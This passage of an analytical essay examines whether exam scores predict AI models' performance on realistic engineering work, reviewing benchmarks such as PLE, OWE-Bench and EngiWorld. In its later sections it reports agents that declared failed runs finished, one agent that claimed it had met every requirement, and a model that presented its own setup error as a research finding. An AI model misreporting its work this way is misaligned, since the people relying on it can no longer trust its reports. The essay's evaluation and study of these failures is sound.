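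Experience appears to work in much the same way. In the mid-level jobs studied, performance improved steadily for about five years and then levelled off, mainly because people had learned most of what they needed to know. If experience helps people largely by teaching them things, a candidate that already knows those things needs less experience. In the invented example, knowledge would then directly contribute more than 0.2.

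I would give this reply considerable weight if "job knowledge" meant the same thing in both cases, but it doesn't.

The tests in this research covered what workers needed in their particular jobs, including much that they had learned on the job. In the 1993 review, tests that matched the job had a correlation of .31 with performance before adjustment. The correlation across all 164 studies, some of which used tests barely related to the job, was .22. A PE exam is closer to the matched kind than a university mechanics exam is, because NCEES starts from a survey of the job. Neither exam covers what an engineer learns about a particular plant, including its pumps and staff.

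Models may also acquire the other abilities by a different route. Engineers write design reports, standards, accident investigations and arguments by email, and models train on some of this. Companies also train models on tasks with many steps, where the model uses software and gets feedback on the result. Most of the coordination that Trevelyan describes takes place in words, so it suits a language model better than physical work would. The third premise is only that learning the exam material need not bring the other abilities, so it still holds if a model has learned them elsewhere, but the evidence that it has must then come from something other than the exam.

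### Which questions are hard, and for whom

The argument assumes that people and models can reach the same score through different abilities. Researchers can check part of this by comparing results on individual questions. If a score means the same thing for both groups, a person and a model with the same ability should have the same chance of getting each question right.

Testing specialists call this property measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper that opposes evaluating AI with human tests, argues that comparisons between people and models aren't valid without it. Testing organisations already look for violations when they check exams for bias. In differential item functioning, a question favours one group over another of equal ability. For example, a mathematics question in difficult English may be harder for second-language speakers than for native speakers who are equally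 good at mathematics.

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to students and chatbots. It uses a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high school students took and 40 quantitative questions from a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 test-takers. Six chatbots, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered each set of questions 20 times.

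For each question, the researchers fitted this model:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

R is the candidate's score on all the other questions, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If only ability matters, β₂ and β₃ are zero. A nonzero β₂ means the question favours one group, and a nonzero β₃ means the size or direction of the advantage changes with ability. The researchers flagged a question when the difference was statistically significant and large enough to matter.

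The analysis flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions. To check for false alarms, it was repeated 50 times with random groups of students in place of the chatbots. These repeats never flagged an entrance exam question, but they repeatedly flagged one of the ten chemistry questions, so that flag is doubtful.

The chemistry results show how similar totals can hide large differences. Averaged over all the questions, the students got 71% right and the chatbots 76%. These are five of the flagged questions:

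| Question | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 6: interpreting a diagram of a solution | 92% | 48% |
| 14: finding a mass from a gas volume | 83% | 46% |
| 15: relating gas volumes to amounts | 78% | 37% |
| 16: tracking concentration through several steps | 43% | 92% |
| 17: conservation of mass in an experiment | 48% | 98% |

Two chemistry specialists examined the flagged questions. They thought the chatbots did well where a formal rule settles the answer and where students tend to fall for a common misconception, but struggled with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. The explanation about long calculations is doubtful, because question 16 also has several steps and the chatbots got it right more than twice as often as the students. The specialists also knew which group each question favoured before they explained why, so it was easy to find a reason.

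The 120 chatbot papers came from only six models, so they vary much less than papers from 120 people would. Zeinfeld and colleagues also warn that the large difference in performance between the older and newer models may have affected the analysis. Neither test was about engineering.

An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024), looked at whole exam papers instead of single questions. It started from the idea that a candidate who gets three out of five questions right will usually get the three easiest. One of its measures counts the pairs of questions in which the candidate misses the easier one but gets the harder one right. A candidate who gets only the three easiest right scores 0, while one who gets only the second, fourth and fifth easiest right scores 5 out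 of a possible 6.

ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all had significantly more unusual answer patterns than students on both a chemistry test and an entrance exam. The models also differed from each other, so even if researchers worked out what a score means for one model, the same score might mean something else for another.

Results from medical exams are similar. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each of which more than 300 medical students had tried, along with questions from school and English exams. It treated more than 20 models as a class of students and worked out which questions were hard for that class. Questions that were hard for people were often trivial for the models. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), the probability that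 a model gave to the right answer did track how hard people found the question, but only modestly, with best correlations of about .33 on the medical licensing exam and .39 on an exam for physician assistants.

The questions that students and language models find difficult overlap, more in some studies than in others. In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, GPT-4 did worse on the more challenging university questions, as students would. In *SciEx* (2024), which used university science exams, weaker models did worse on the questions students found hard, but Claude and GPT-4V did better on the questions rated harder. The paper suggests that some "easy" questions recur every year, so students learn the solutions by heart, and that long written questions may be hard for students but easy for models.

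These studies support the view that a model's total score can't be interpreted like a student's. They don't show that models are worse at the job, since many of the differences favoured the models and none of the questions involved visiting a site or dealing with a difficult client. The method also becomes less useful as models improve. A model that gets 98% of an exam right makes too few mistakes to form a pattern, so its paper will look much like an excellent student's, even if their other abilities differ.

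## Tests built from real engineering assignments

Researchers can test those other abilities directly by giving a model the documents an engineer would receive for part of a job and asking for the files an engineer would produce. Psychologists call this a work-sample test. Sackett and colleagues found that work samples predict people's job performance no better than tests of job knowledge do, but they are much more informative for models, because a model's knowledge is a poor guide to its other skills.

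To take such a test, a model needs a harness, the surrounding software that lets it work through a task in many steps using files, other software and code. A model working this way is called an agent.

The most thorough test of this kind for engineers is *Physical-Engineering's Last Exam* (PLE), which a Google team (Han, Zhuang and colleagues) published in October 2026. PLE has 85 tasks: 30 mechanical, 27 electrical, 18 civil and 10 structural. The team ran 14 models in up to seven harnesses each, with no internet and six hours per attempt. The best combination, Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 50.6%.

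### A memo about drains

In one civil engineering task, a colleague asks the agent to check Section 2 of the Phase 3 cost estimate against the plans before the estimate goes to a surety broker, who arranges a bond guaranteeing that the work will be finished. The agent must write a Word memo, ready for the colleague to sign, with the corrected subtotal, the revised bond figure, and a table of every changed quantity or price that cites the plan sheet supporting each change.

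To do this, the agent has to find the estimate spreadsheet and three drainage sheets in a nine-sheet set of plans. It also needs a report on the hydraulic grade line, the level to which water would rise in the drains. It then compares the quantities in the estimate with those on the drawings, applies the pricing rules in the request, recalculates the section's total, and writes the memo. The arithmetic is probably easier than most of the FE exam.

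The difficulty comes more from the files supplied with the task. Tasks like this one come with 50 to 112 files, including calculation reports, meeting minutes, email threads and superseded drawings. PLE tasks average 61 files, and one has 207. An exam question about a beam usually gives only the span, the load and the section. In this task, the agent has to work out which of two drawings is current before it can calculate anything.

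The engineer who wrote the task also wrote a list of weighted yes-or-no checks. The check for stating the corrected subtotal as $1,303,717.70 has a weight of 10, while checks on presentation have a weight of 1. Claude Opus 5.5 reads the finished memo and decides which checks the memo passes. The score is the weight of the passed checks divided by the total weight.

### Who wrote the tasks

Practising engineers wrote 44 of PLE's 85 tasks from start to finish, including the invented project files. Han and colleagues hired the engineers through Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, and paid an average of $4,663 per task, which helps explain why PLE has so few tasks.

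The other 41 tasks are "co-authored". An engineer wrote a brief, and an agent running Claude Opus 5 collected public documents, such as standards, drawing sets and manufacturers' data, and used them to build a task with a reference solution and a grading program. A second agent running the same model then tried to solve the task, usually three times. If the second agent's average score was above a target, the first agent studied how it had succeeded and made the task harder. Finally, an engineer checked the task and could also make it harder.

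These tasks are mostly design work. In one, the agent has to size the switchboards, cable trays and 32 circuits of a low-voltage electrical system. In another, it gets a 3D model of an equipment hall with 128 cabinets and has to route the cable trays, power lines, chilled-water pipes and sprinklers overhead without collisions. Co-authored tasks require about five files on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 spent 97 minutes on each attempt, compared with 31 minutes for tasks that engineers wrote alone.

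PLE's assignments are realistic, but none comes whole from a real project. Engineers made up both the requests and the files for half of them. For the other half, an agent assembled real documents around an engineer's brief.

### What one failed check costs

A hard constraint is a safety or feasibility requirement whose breach makes a design unacceptable. A cable that would overheat breaks one. A missing citation breaks only a soft constraint. For 37 of the co-authored tasks, the grading program checks about 30 constraints per task and scores each item in the deliverable with this formula:

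s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′

Here s is the item's score, and p is the fraction of the item's constraints, hard and soft, that the design meets. G is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. O′ rates how good the design is, usually how cheap, from 0 to 1. The task's score is the average of its items' scores.

To get O′ for a task about cost, the program first calculates O, a lower bound on the cost of any acceptable design divided by the cost of the agent's design. It then rescales O so that a "naive" design, which meets the constraints but makes no attempt to save money, gets zero:

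O′ = (O − O_naive) / (1 − O_naive)

Negative values count as zero. If the lower bound is $100,000 and the naive design costs $125,000, O_naive is 0.8. An agent whose design costs about $111,000 then has an O of 0.9 and an O′ of 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, because it achieved half the possible improvement in O.

These are the scores for a few designs:

| Design | p | G | O′ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets 91% of constraints but fails a hard one | 0.91 | 0 | any | 0.36 |
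| Meets everything, achieves half the possible improvement | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Meets everything, costs the same as the naive design | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Meets every hard constraint but only 85% overall, costs the same as the naive design | 0.85 | 1 | 0 | 0.34 |

Under PLE's formula, a design that meets nine of ten constraints scores 0.36 if the one it misses is a hard constraint, no matter how cheap the design is, whereas nine right answers out of ten on a multiple-choice exam earn 90%, whichever one is wrong.

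The formula still penalizes unsafe designs less than an employer would. In the table, the design that fails a hard constraint outscores a safe one with untidy paperwork and no savings. A firm could build the safe design right away, but the other is of little use until somebody finds and fixes the fault.

The share of designs that meet every hard constraint is more telling than the average score. On the co-authored tasks, the designs that Claude Opus 5.5 produced in Claude Code met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the designs met every hard constraint.

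These two figures are consistent even if the agent has no special weakness at safety. If a design has nine hard constraints and the agent has a 91% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it meets all nine 0.91⁹ of the time, or 43%. Nine is a guess, and real constraints are not independent, because a thicker pipe also affects the pump and the ceiling space. Under the same assumptions, the agent would have to meet each constraint 98.8% of the time for nine designs in ten to meet all nine. Going from 91% to 98.8% would more than double the number of usable designs, while on an exam it would only make an excellent mark slightly better.

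The 44 tasks that engineers wrote alone have no such gate. They are marked like a university exam, where a wrong answer loses only its own marks, so a memo with the wrong subtotal can still earn credit for its table and layout. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 53.1% on these tasks and 48.0% on the co-authored ones.

Its results by discipline were 69.9% for civil, 50.7% for electrical, 46.6% for structural and 40.5% for mechanical. If scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of about 30 points, which is plausible when they range from 0 to nearly 100, the standard error of the average is over 9 points for the ten structural tasks and over 5 for the thirty mechanical ones. Civil's lead over mechanical is probably real, at least for these tasks. The order of electrical, structural and mechanical could easily change with a new set of tasks, so these results don't establish that models are better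 at structural engineering than at mechanical.

### Tasks chosen because models fail them

The tasks in the co-authored half of PLE were made harder until Claude Opus 5 scored below a target, which Han and colleagues don't state. Its low score on that half therefore partly reflects how the tasks were developed, much as a licensing exam would produce low scores if the board removed every question most candidates could answer.

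Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) are more open about this in *OWE-Bench*, another engineering test. They rejected a task in its current form if a leading agent got two-thirds of the way from the starting solution to the estimated best one. About 400 tasks passed the automated checks, and 26 made the final set. They write that low scores partly result from this selection and do not describe performance on typical engineering work.

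The selection can't fully explain the results on PLE. Han and colleagues describe no similar step for the tasks that engineers wrote alone, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 5 points higher on those. The comparison is rough because the marking differs, and the engineers presumably knew they were writing for a hard test. Still, the agents lost nearly half the marks on these tasks.

The top of the scale may also be out of reach. The formula compares each design with a lower bound on cost, which no acceptable design can beat and possibly none can match. If the cheapest achievable design in the example above cost $104,000, its O′ would be 0.81 and the highest score any engineer could get would be 88%.

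Marking errors can also lower a model's score. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports on physicists' review of answers that had been marked wrong on six physics tests. In most of the cases they audited, the fault lay in the grader, the reference solution or the question. After they corrected or removed the flawed items, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one test rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Gull and colleagues' first program for marking engineering answers similarly marked down valid methods that differed from its own.

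PLE's gate would make such a mistake serious. If the grading program has one hard constraint wrong, every correct design fails that constraint and loses the 60% of the marks that depend on G. Han and colleagues had the reference answers independently audited and had an engineer review every co-authored task. Those reviews probably caught most errors, but the best agent scored zero on two of the 85 tasks in every run, and an outsider can't tell whether those tasks are very hard or broken.

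### No engineer sat it

Engineers wrote, checked and hardened the tasks, but Han and colleagues report no human scores on them. A model's score of 50.6% therefore doesn't mean it is half as good as an engineer, because an engineer might not score 100%.

A careful engineer might do surprisingly badly. Under the formula, an engineer who delivers a conventional design that meets every requirement, without trying to reduce its cost, scores 40% on a co-authored task. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 48%, but many clients would be happier with the conventional design. Most engineers would beat the naive baseline somewhat, and they would probably meet the hard constraints more than 41% of the time, especially with a colleague to check their work. We can't be sure until some engineers take the test with the same folders and the same six hours. We would learn a good deal from testing even ten engineers on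 a dozen tasks.

Claude Opus 5.5 also marked the memos and reports that make up half the benchmark, including its own. To check whether this affected the scores, Han and colleagues had the same work marked again by Claude Opus 5.5 and by other models. The second pass by Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the first on 98.7% of the checks, and Gemini 4 Argon agreed with that second pass on 95.5%. When Gemini marked the work, its own score on the 44 engineer-written tasks rose by 3.6 points and that of Claude Opus 5.5 rose by 1.3. The difference of 2.3 points is the two models' combined bias towards their own work.

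Spread over all 85 tasks, that is a little over one point, far too small to explain the scores. It does matter for small gaps, such as the 2.3 points between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the re-marking included no OpenAI model. All these comparisons are also between models, so if all the judges tend to accept a confident paragraph that an engineer would reject, the comparisons won't reveal it.

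Scores on a single task vary widely between runs. Over three runs of the same task in the same harness, Claude Opus 5.5's best and worst scores were 15.4 points apart on average, and in about one case in six they were at least 30 points apart. The overall average was much steadier, at 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6% in Claude Code. That is steady enough for comparing models, but a firm that wants one drainage memo gets one run, which may score well below the average.

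### Newer models and hidden tests

Google is releasing 29 of the tasks and keeping 56 private, so that models can't train on them. According to 雷峰网's *91% ≈ 0%？*, an article in the Chinese technology press from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored 48.3% on the 56 hidden tasks. If so, it must have scored about 55% on the public ones to average 50.6% overall. That would make the public tasks a little easier, which is worth remembering when somebody announces a score on them. (GPT-6 Astra's score on all 85 tasks is also 48.3%, so the article may have mixed up two numbers.)

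The best evidence on later models comes from OWE-Bench, which Mercor published in November. Cole and colleagues tested fourteen models, eight times each, on 26 long tasks. A score of 0% means the model did no better than the starting solution, and 100% means it matched the estimated best attainable result. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 54.6%, 13 points above Claude Opus 5.5, the leader on PLE. PLE's 50.6% is therefore probably already out of date, although most of OWE-Bench's tasks are in software and scientific computing.

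Five of its tasks are physical engineering. In three, the agent rebuilds a part in design software from drawings or scans. In the fourth, the agent improves a procedure for sizing concrete buildings, and the graders then apply the procedure to ten buildings of 6 to 20 storeys that the agent has never seen. As in PLE, a design earns marks for low cost only after it passes the structural checks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 57.3% on the five tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored at least 1.8 points higher.

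The fifth task is to design an electric aircraft. The agent gets a working starting design, a catalogue of parts and the autopilot's code. It has up to eight hours to measure parts in a limited number of bench tests, write its own models of the physics and fly a few practice flights. A private simulator then flies the finished aircraft 34 times, in different winds and with small differences in how it was built. Across all the models, one of 112 attempts, by Claude Fable 5.2, reached the top of the scale.

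An exam has nothing like this, because the examiner decides which conditions matter and prints them in the question. The aircraft's designer has to guess what might go wrong and test for it. Cole and colleagues found that models scored an average of 18 points lower on hidden cases than on cases they had been able to test, across the 21 OWE-Bench tasks that allowed the comparison. The models' forecasts of their hidden scores were too high by an average of 21 points.

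More time helped every model, so these scores partly reflect the time limits the researchers set. Cole and colleagues also warn against reading the scores as percentages of human ability. Mercor sells the services of the experts who write such tests, and would lose business if everyone agreed that models had mastered the work.

### Handing a design to the next program

Engineers spend much of the day using specialised software, but PLE mostly marks the finished files. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, October 2026) tests how well agents use the software itself. It has 1,301 tasks in 26 applications for drawing parts, simulating loads, programming machine tools, modelling buildings, laying out circuits and making 3D graphics. On some tasks the agent sees screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard, and on others it types commands and writes scripts.

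Except on the optimisation tasks, a run earns credit only if its files meet every criterion. Gao and colleagues ran seven models on a sample of 306 tasks. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 44.7 out of 100. It scored 48.6 with typed commands and 40.5 with the mouse. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.3 with commands but only 2.0 with the mouse.

The most striking failures came on tasks that passed a design through several programs in turn, where only 6 of 168 runs succeeded. In one failed run, a drawing lost its scale when the agent imported it into the next program. In another, a table of circuit board dimensions had the wrong column name, so the next program couldn't use it. Junior engineers make mistakes like these too, but someone notices when a part appears on the screen a thousand times too big, whereas the agents often carried on despite the error.

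Four of these tasks also have a freer version, with the same engineering target but no prescribed software or order of steps. All 28 runs on the prescribed versions failed, while 13 of the 28 runs on the free versions succeeded. The models could evidently produce some of these designs when they chose their own software and steps. Whether the prescribed method matters depends on the workplace. An engineer working alone can use any program that gives the right answer, but one whose colleagues need the engineering model in a particular format usually can't.

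Most failed runs of the two strongest models ended with the model announcing that it had finished (87% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 74% for Claude Opus 5). One agent gave a mounting hole a role that didn't match the original circuit board, then reported that it had met every requirement. Together with the optimistic forecasts in OWE-Bench, this suggests that these agents are poor at judging whether their own work is ready, a weakness separate from any gaps in their engineering knowledge. Models were good at finding planted errors in Apostolakis and colleagues' truss test, but each error was in a short, tidy solution, whereas engineers have to find mistakes without being told which page to check.

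EngiWorld has its own limits. Many of its tasks are closer to software exercises than to assignments, because experts took them from user guides, forums and textbooks, among other places. More than half of the failed mouse runs ended at the step limit, and some might have succeeded with more steps. The average also includes 3D graphics, where every model did best, and only 16 tasks on programming machine tools, where no model scored above 12.5. All seven models are older than the leaders on OWE-Bench.

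### Comparison with a professional's work

OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, covers 44 occupations, including mechanical and industrial engineering, and uses tasks from experienced professionals. To grade a model, experts compare its work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer.

GDPval supplies the human comparison that PLE lacks. If experts prefer the model's report to a professional's half the time, they consider the model about as good as that professional at writing that report. But a preference doesn't show that either piece of work is acceptable. An expert can pick the better of two bracket designs even if both would crack, and may prefer a well-presented design that would crack to a dull one that would hold. PLE's hard constraints catch designs that fail in this way. GDPval's headline figure is also an average over 44 occupations, most of which have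 nothing to do with engineering, so a high figure could be consistent with either a poor or a very good result for mechanical engineers.

Agents' Last Exam has the same difficulty. A group at the University of California, Berkeley leads the test, which came out in June 2026. Snorkel AI, one of its funders, describes 122 reference tasks with verifiable outcomes in 55 branches of non-physical industry. Gao and colleagues count only 25 of its tasks that involve engineering or digital content such as 3D graphics.

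At launch, GPT-5.5 led with a pass rate of 24.0%, according to VentureBeat's *Surprise upset*. By July, the best score was 30.6%, according to The Aggregate Digest (2026), which lists the model as "GPT-5 Sol", apparently GPT-5.6 Sol. With 122 tasks and a pass rate around 30%, the standard error is about 4 points, so the 6.6-point rise is suggestive at most. Neither score is much evidence about engineers, since most of the tasks belong to other professions.

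AI tests in general cover engineering work thinly. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* sorts the prompts in 29 AI tests by occupation. It counts an occupation as covered if just one of its tasks has at least five prompts, and 19 of the 56 occupations in architecture and engineering meet that threshold.

### What no folder contains

PLE could include a version of the maintenance manager's request to hang a hoist from the beam over the pump room on Saturday. This would be a much better test than the exam question about the same beam. The folder would hold the drawings, the lifting standard and a superseded drawing with the wrong beam size. A good agent would find them, check the beam and its bolts, and write a sensible reply.

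The folder would have to contain everything that matters, because the graders need a settled answer. In the real pump room, a beam might have a hole that was cut after the drawing was made, and an engineer would find it by going to look. None of these tests includes a site visit, and a photograph in the folder isn't much of a substitute, because the photographer has already chosen what to show.

PLE's agents also have email and chat applications, but no client to answer questions such as whether the motor really weighs two tonnes. The brief arrives once and stays the same until the agent hands in its files. The engineers in Jonassen's and Trevelyan's studies faced harder conditions. Researchers could test how agents handle some of these difficulties by having a second model play a client who changes the request after two hours. Such a test would be harder to mark, and the simulated client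 would probably be more reasonable than some real clients.

Liability is missing for the simpler reason that a test can't give an agent anything to lose by getting the work wrong. The colleague signs the drainage memo and has to explain why if the bond turns out to be too small. A test can still measure whether the memo was fit to sign.

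## Whether exam scores predict work scores across models

A single PLE task can cost thousands of dollars to write, but a model's exam scores are usually public soon after its release. If the models with the best exam scores also did the best work, a firm could look up those scores instead of running a work-sample test.

Exam scores could plausibly predict work scores across models. In people, job knowledge correlates with job performance at about .40. Across language models, scores on quite different tests often correlate much more strongly.

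### One scale for many tests

*Benchmark scores are well correlated*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares how 15 AI tests rank the models that took them. The median rank correlation is 0.79 between two tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. A model that ranks high in mathematics therefore usually ranks high in coding too.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI also used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum accounts for about half of the variation. GPQA Diamond, an exam of 198 graduate-level science questions, has the largest weight, 0.30. CadEval, a test of computer-aided design, has a weight of 0.24. The sum's true share of the variation may be a little less than half, because Epoch AI filled gaps in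 its data with estimates from similar models, which probably makes the scores look more closely correlated than they are.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts this common factor on a scale. It assumes that a model's expected score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. Fitting the curves for many tests together makes it possible to compare models that took different tests (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025). Epoch AI fixes the scale of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Across 53 models, the index correlates at 0.93 with ratings from a site where people choose the better of two answers (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

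Exam scores also predict how well models work as agents, at least when the models differ widely. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) used scores on simple tests to predict how GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do on two collections of agent tasks. The predictions were accurate, even though they were based on models that were much worse at those tasks. Scores on a test of writing short programs contributed much to the predictions.

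*Messier* (2026) is a newer collection of results from many agent tests. A scale built only from those results ranks 74 models much as the ECI does, with a rank correlation of 0.84, though the two aren't fully independent because the ECI includes some agent tests. So a model that scores 90% on a science exam is very probably a better choice for engineering work than one that scores 40%.

### Models of different ages

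Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. Any two skills that improve over time will correlate across models released over many years, even if neither skill helps the other. The paper's own capability scale agrees closely with the ECI, but the paper cautions that almost any competent measure would.

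Total scores can also correlate when two tests measure different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 tests, reports a correlation of 0.57 between a test for bias and a test of record matching. But the models' answers to individual questions suggest two separate abilities more strongly than that correlation implies.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but they rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each.

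A model with better exam scores might also write better drainage memos, or its memos might improve only if the developer has worked on tasks of that kind. Test scores look much the same in both cases, but the difference matters to an engineering firm. In the second case, the exam score doesn't show whether the developer has done that work.

Epoch AI found a little evidence that a model's strengths depend on what its developer concentrates on. The second component, after the common factor, was only borderline significant, but it separated agent tasks from video and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, which had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

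### What a narrow range does to a correlation

A firm buying a model today chooses among a few leading ones, not between models as far apart as GPT-3.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The leading models' exam scores are close together, which weakens the correlation between exam scores and work scores. The same thing happens when psychologists compare test scores with job performance only among people who already have the job.

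Let r be the correlation between exam and work scores across all models, and let u be the standard deviation of the leaders' exam scores divided by that of all models. If we measure both kinds of score in standard deviations, exam scores account for r² of the variation in work scores across all models, and everything else accounts for 1 − r². Among the leaders, the first part shrinks to r²u² because their exam scores vary less, but the second part stays the same. The correlation among the leaders is therefore:

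r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.2, the formula gives 0.18/0.47, or about 0.38. If scores follow a bell curve and we pick two models at random from the full range, the one with the higher exam score does better work about 86% of the time. If we pick both from among the leaders, this falls to about 62%. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter at every score, so it is only a rough guide for real test scores.

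A u of 0.2 is realistic. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists 138 results as of September 2026, ranging from 27% to 95%, and 26 of them are above 90%. The standard deviation of those 26, in percentage points, is about a twelfth of that for the whole list. Percentage points overstate the narrowing, because going from 90% to 95% halves a model's errors. The ratio is a little over a fifth in log-odds, which account for this.

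Chance also matters more when scores are close. On 198 questions, the standard error for a model that scores 94% is about 1.7 points, and the top ten models span only 2.3 points. A different set of questions could easily put them in another order.

The S-shaped curve also makes estimates of capability less precise at high scores. Its slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the score. This product is 0.25 at a score of 50% but only about 0.05 at 95%, so a one-point error in the score causes about five times as large an error in estimated capability at 95% as at 50%. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the ECI, in which the uncertainty of an estimate from one test is 0.75 ECI points at a lower score and 4 at 95%. The real loss of precision is probably smaller, because scores vary less by chance near the maximum.

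A narrow range of scores may help explain why some researchers find almost no relationship between exams and agent work. *APTBench* (2025) compares general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding with four agent tests, and most of the correlations are negative. A narrow range can weaken a correlation but can't by itself make it negative. The negative values may be due to chance, or to developers improving one kind of skill at the expense of the other.

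*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also reports weak correlations, in this case between scores on tests of reading long documents and scores on tests of agent work. But it covers only ten models, and it correlates the sizes of the score gaps between models without regard to which model scored higher.

### Seven models on a science exam and on PLE

Seven of the models that Han and colleagues tested on PLE also appear in Vals AI's list. Each PLE score below is from the harness in which the model did best.

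| Model | GPQA Diamond | PLE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.45% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.44% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.43% | 42.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.18% | 34.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 85.61% | 25.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 78.54% | 5.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.44% | 0.7% |

The correlation between exam scores and PLE scores across all seven models is about 0.77, mostly because the two models with the lowest exam scores also did worst on PLE. Among the top four, the PLE ranking is almost the reverse of the exam ranking. If the two rankings were unrelated, one at least this close to a full reversal would occur one time in six, so this is not evidence that models better at science exams are worse at engineering. But the model that led the whole GPQA list scored 28 points below Claude Opus 5 on PLE. It also scored below GLM 5.2, whose exam score was almost ten points lower.

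Both tests used the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a change of version is unlikely to explain its low score. A badly chosen harness is also an unlikely explanation, since the model scored between 13.3% and 14.2% in all seven harnesses. The marking bias that Han and colleagues measured is much too small to explain the score.

Claude Opus 5 helped build and harden almost half of the PLE tasks, which may have raised or lowered its score.

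The best model on PLE, Claude Opus 5.5, has no GPQA score in the list. Vals AI stopped running GPQA on new models because so many scored near the maximum.

GPQA is a science exam, and some of its questions are about genetics or quantum physics, which few engineers need, but the pattern is similar for a mechanics test. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about 5 points apart on the truss test, where both scored above 90%, and 34 points apart on PLE.

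PLE also requires skill as an agent, which neither GPQA nor the truss test measures. Across all models and harnesses, 23.2% of runs scored zero, and a quarter of those ended without a file the graders could mark. A model that works out the right pipe sizes but never saves the schedule gets no credit. Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore know more engineering than its score of 14.2% suggests. A developer would want to know which skill is missing, but a firm needs a model with both skills to produce the schedule.

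The Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete freelance projects, including architecture and computer-aided design, shows a similar gap. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored 93.18% on GPQA, but according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3% of the freelance projects and Claude Fable 5 on 16.1%.

### Choosing among the leaders

A broad index such as the ECI may be a better guide to the leading models than any one exam. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give ECI scores for four models that also took PLE: 169 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 166 for Gemini 4 Argon and 157 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their best PLE scores follow the same order, at 50.6%, 48.3%, 43.2% and 28.2%. This is only four models, but it makes sense that the ECI would do better, because combining many tests reduces the effect of chance on any one of them and some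 of the tests involve work as an agent.

Small differences on the index are still a poor reason to buy one model over another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, three points below the figure in the newsletter. Epoch AI refits the whole scale as results come in, so a model's score can change even when its own results haven't.

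The best model also depends on the work. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra led overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Claude Fable 5.1 outscored it in software engineering, 167 to 164.

Even an exam whose scores had a correlation of 0.9 with PLE scores would not reliably identify the best model. The 14 models' best PLE scores have a standard deviation of about 18 points, so a prediction from such an exam would typically be wrong by √(1 − 0.81) × 18, or about 8 points. The five best models on PLE are all within 8 points of each other. An exam score is a good reason to drop a much weaker model from a shortlist, but a firm that wants the best of the remaining models has to try them on its own work.

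A correlation also can't show whether any of the models is competent. If every model's PLE score fell by half, the correlation with exam scores would stay the same. Judging competence requires comparing a model's work with a standard.

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The models got about as much background as a new employee would and one attempt at each task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its staff.

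Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements they met may be the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a major finding about the models. Epoch AI would have rejected the work that scored 65%, or sent it back for changes, if an employee had handed it in.

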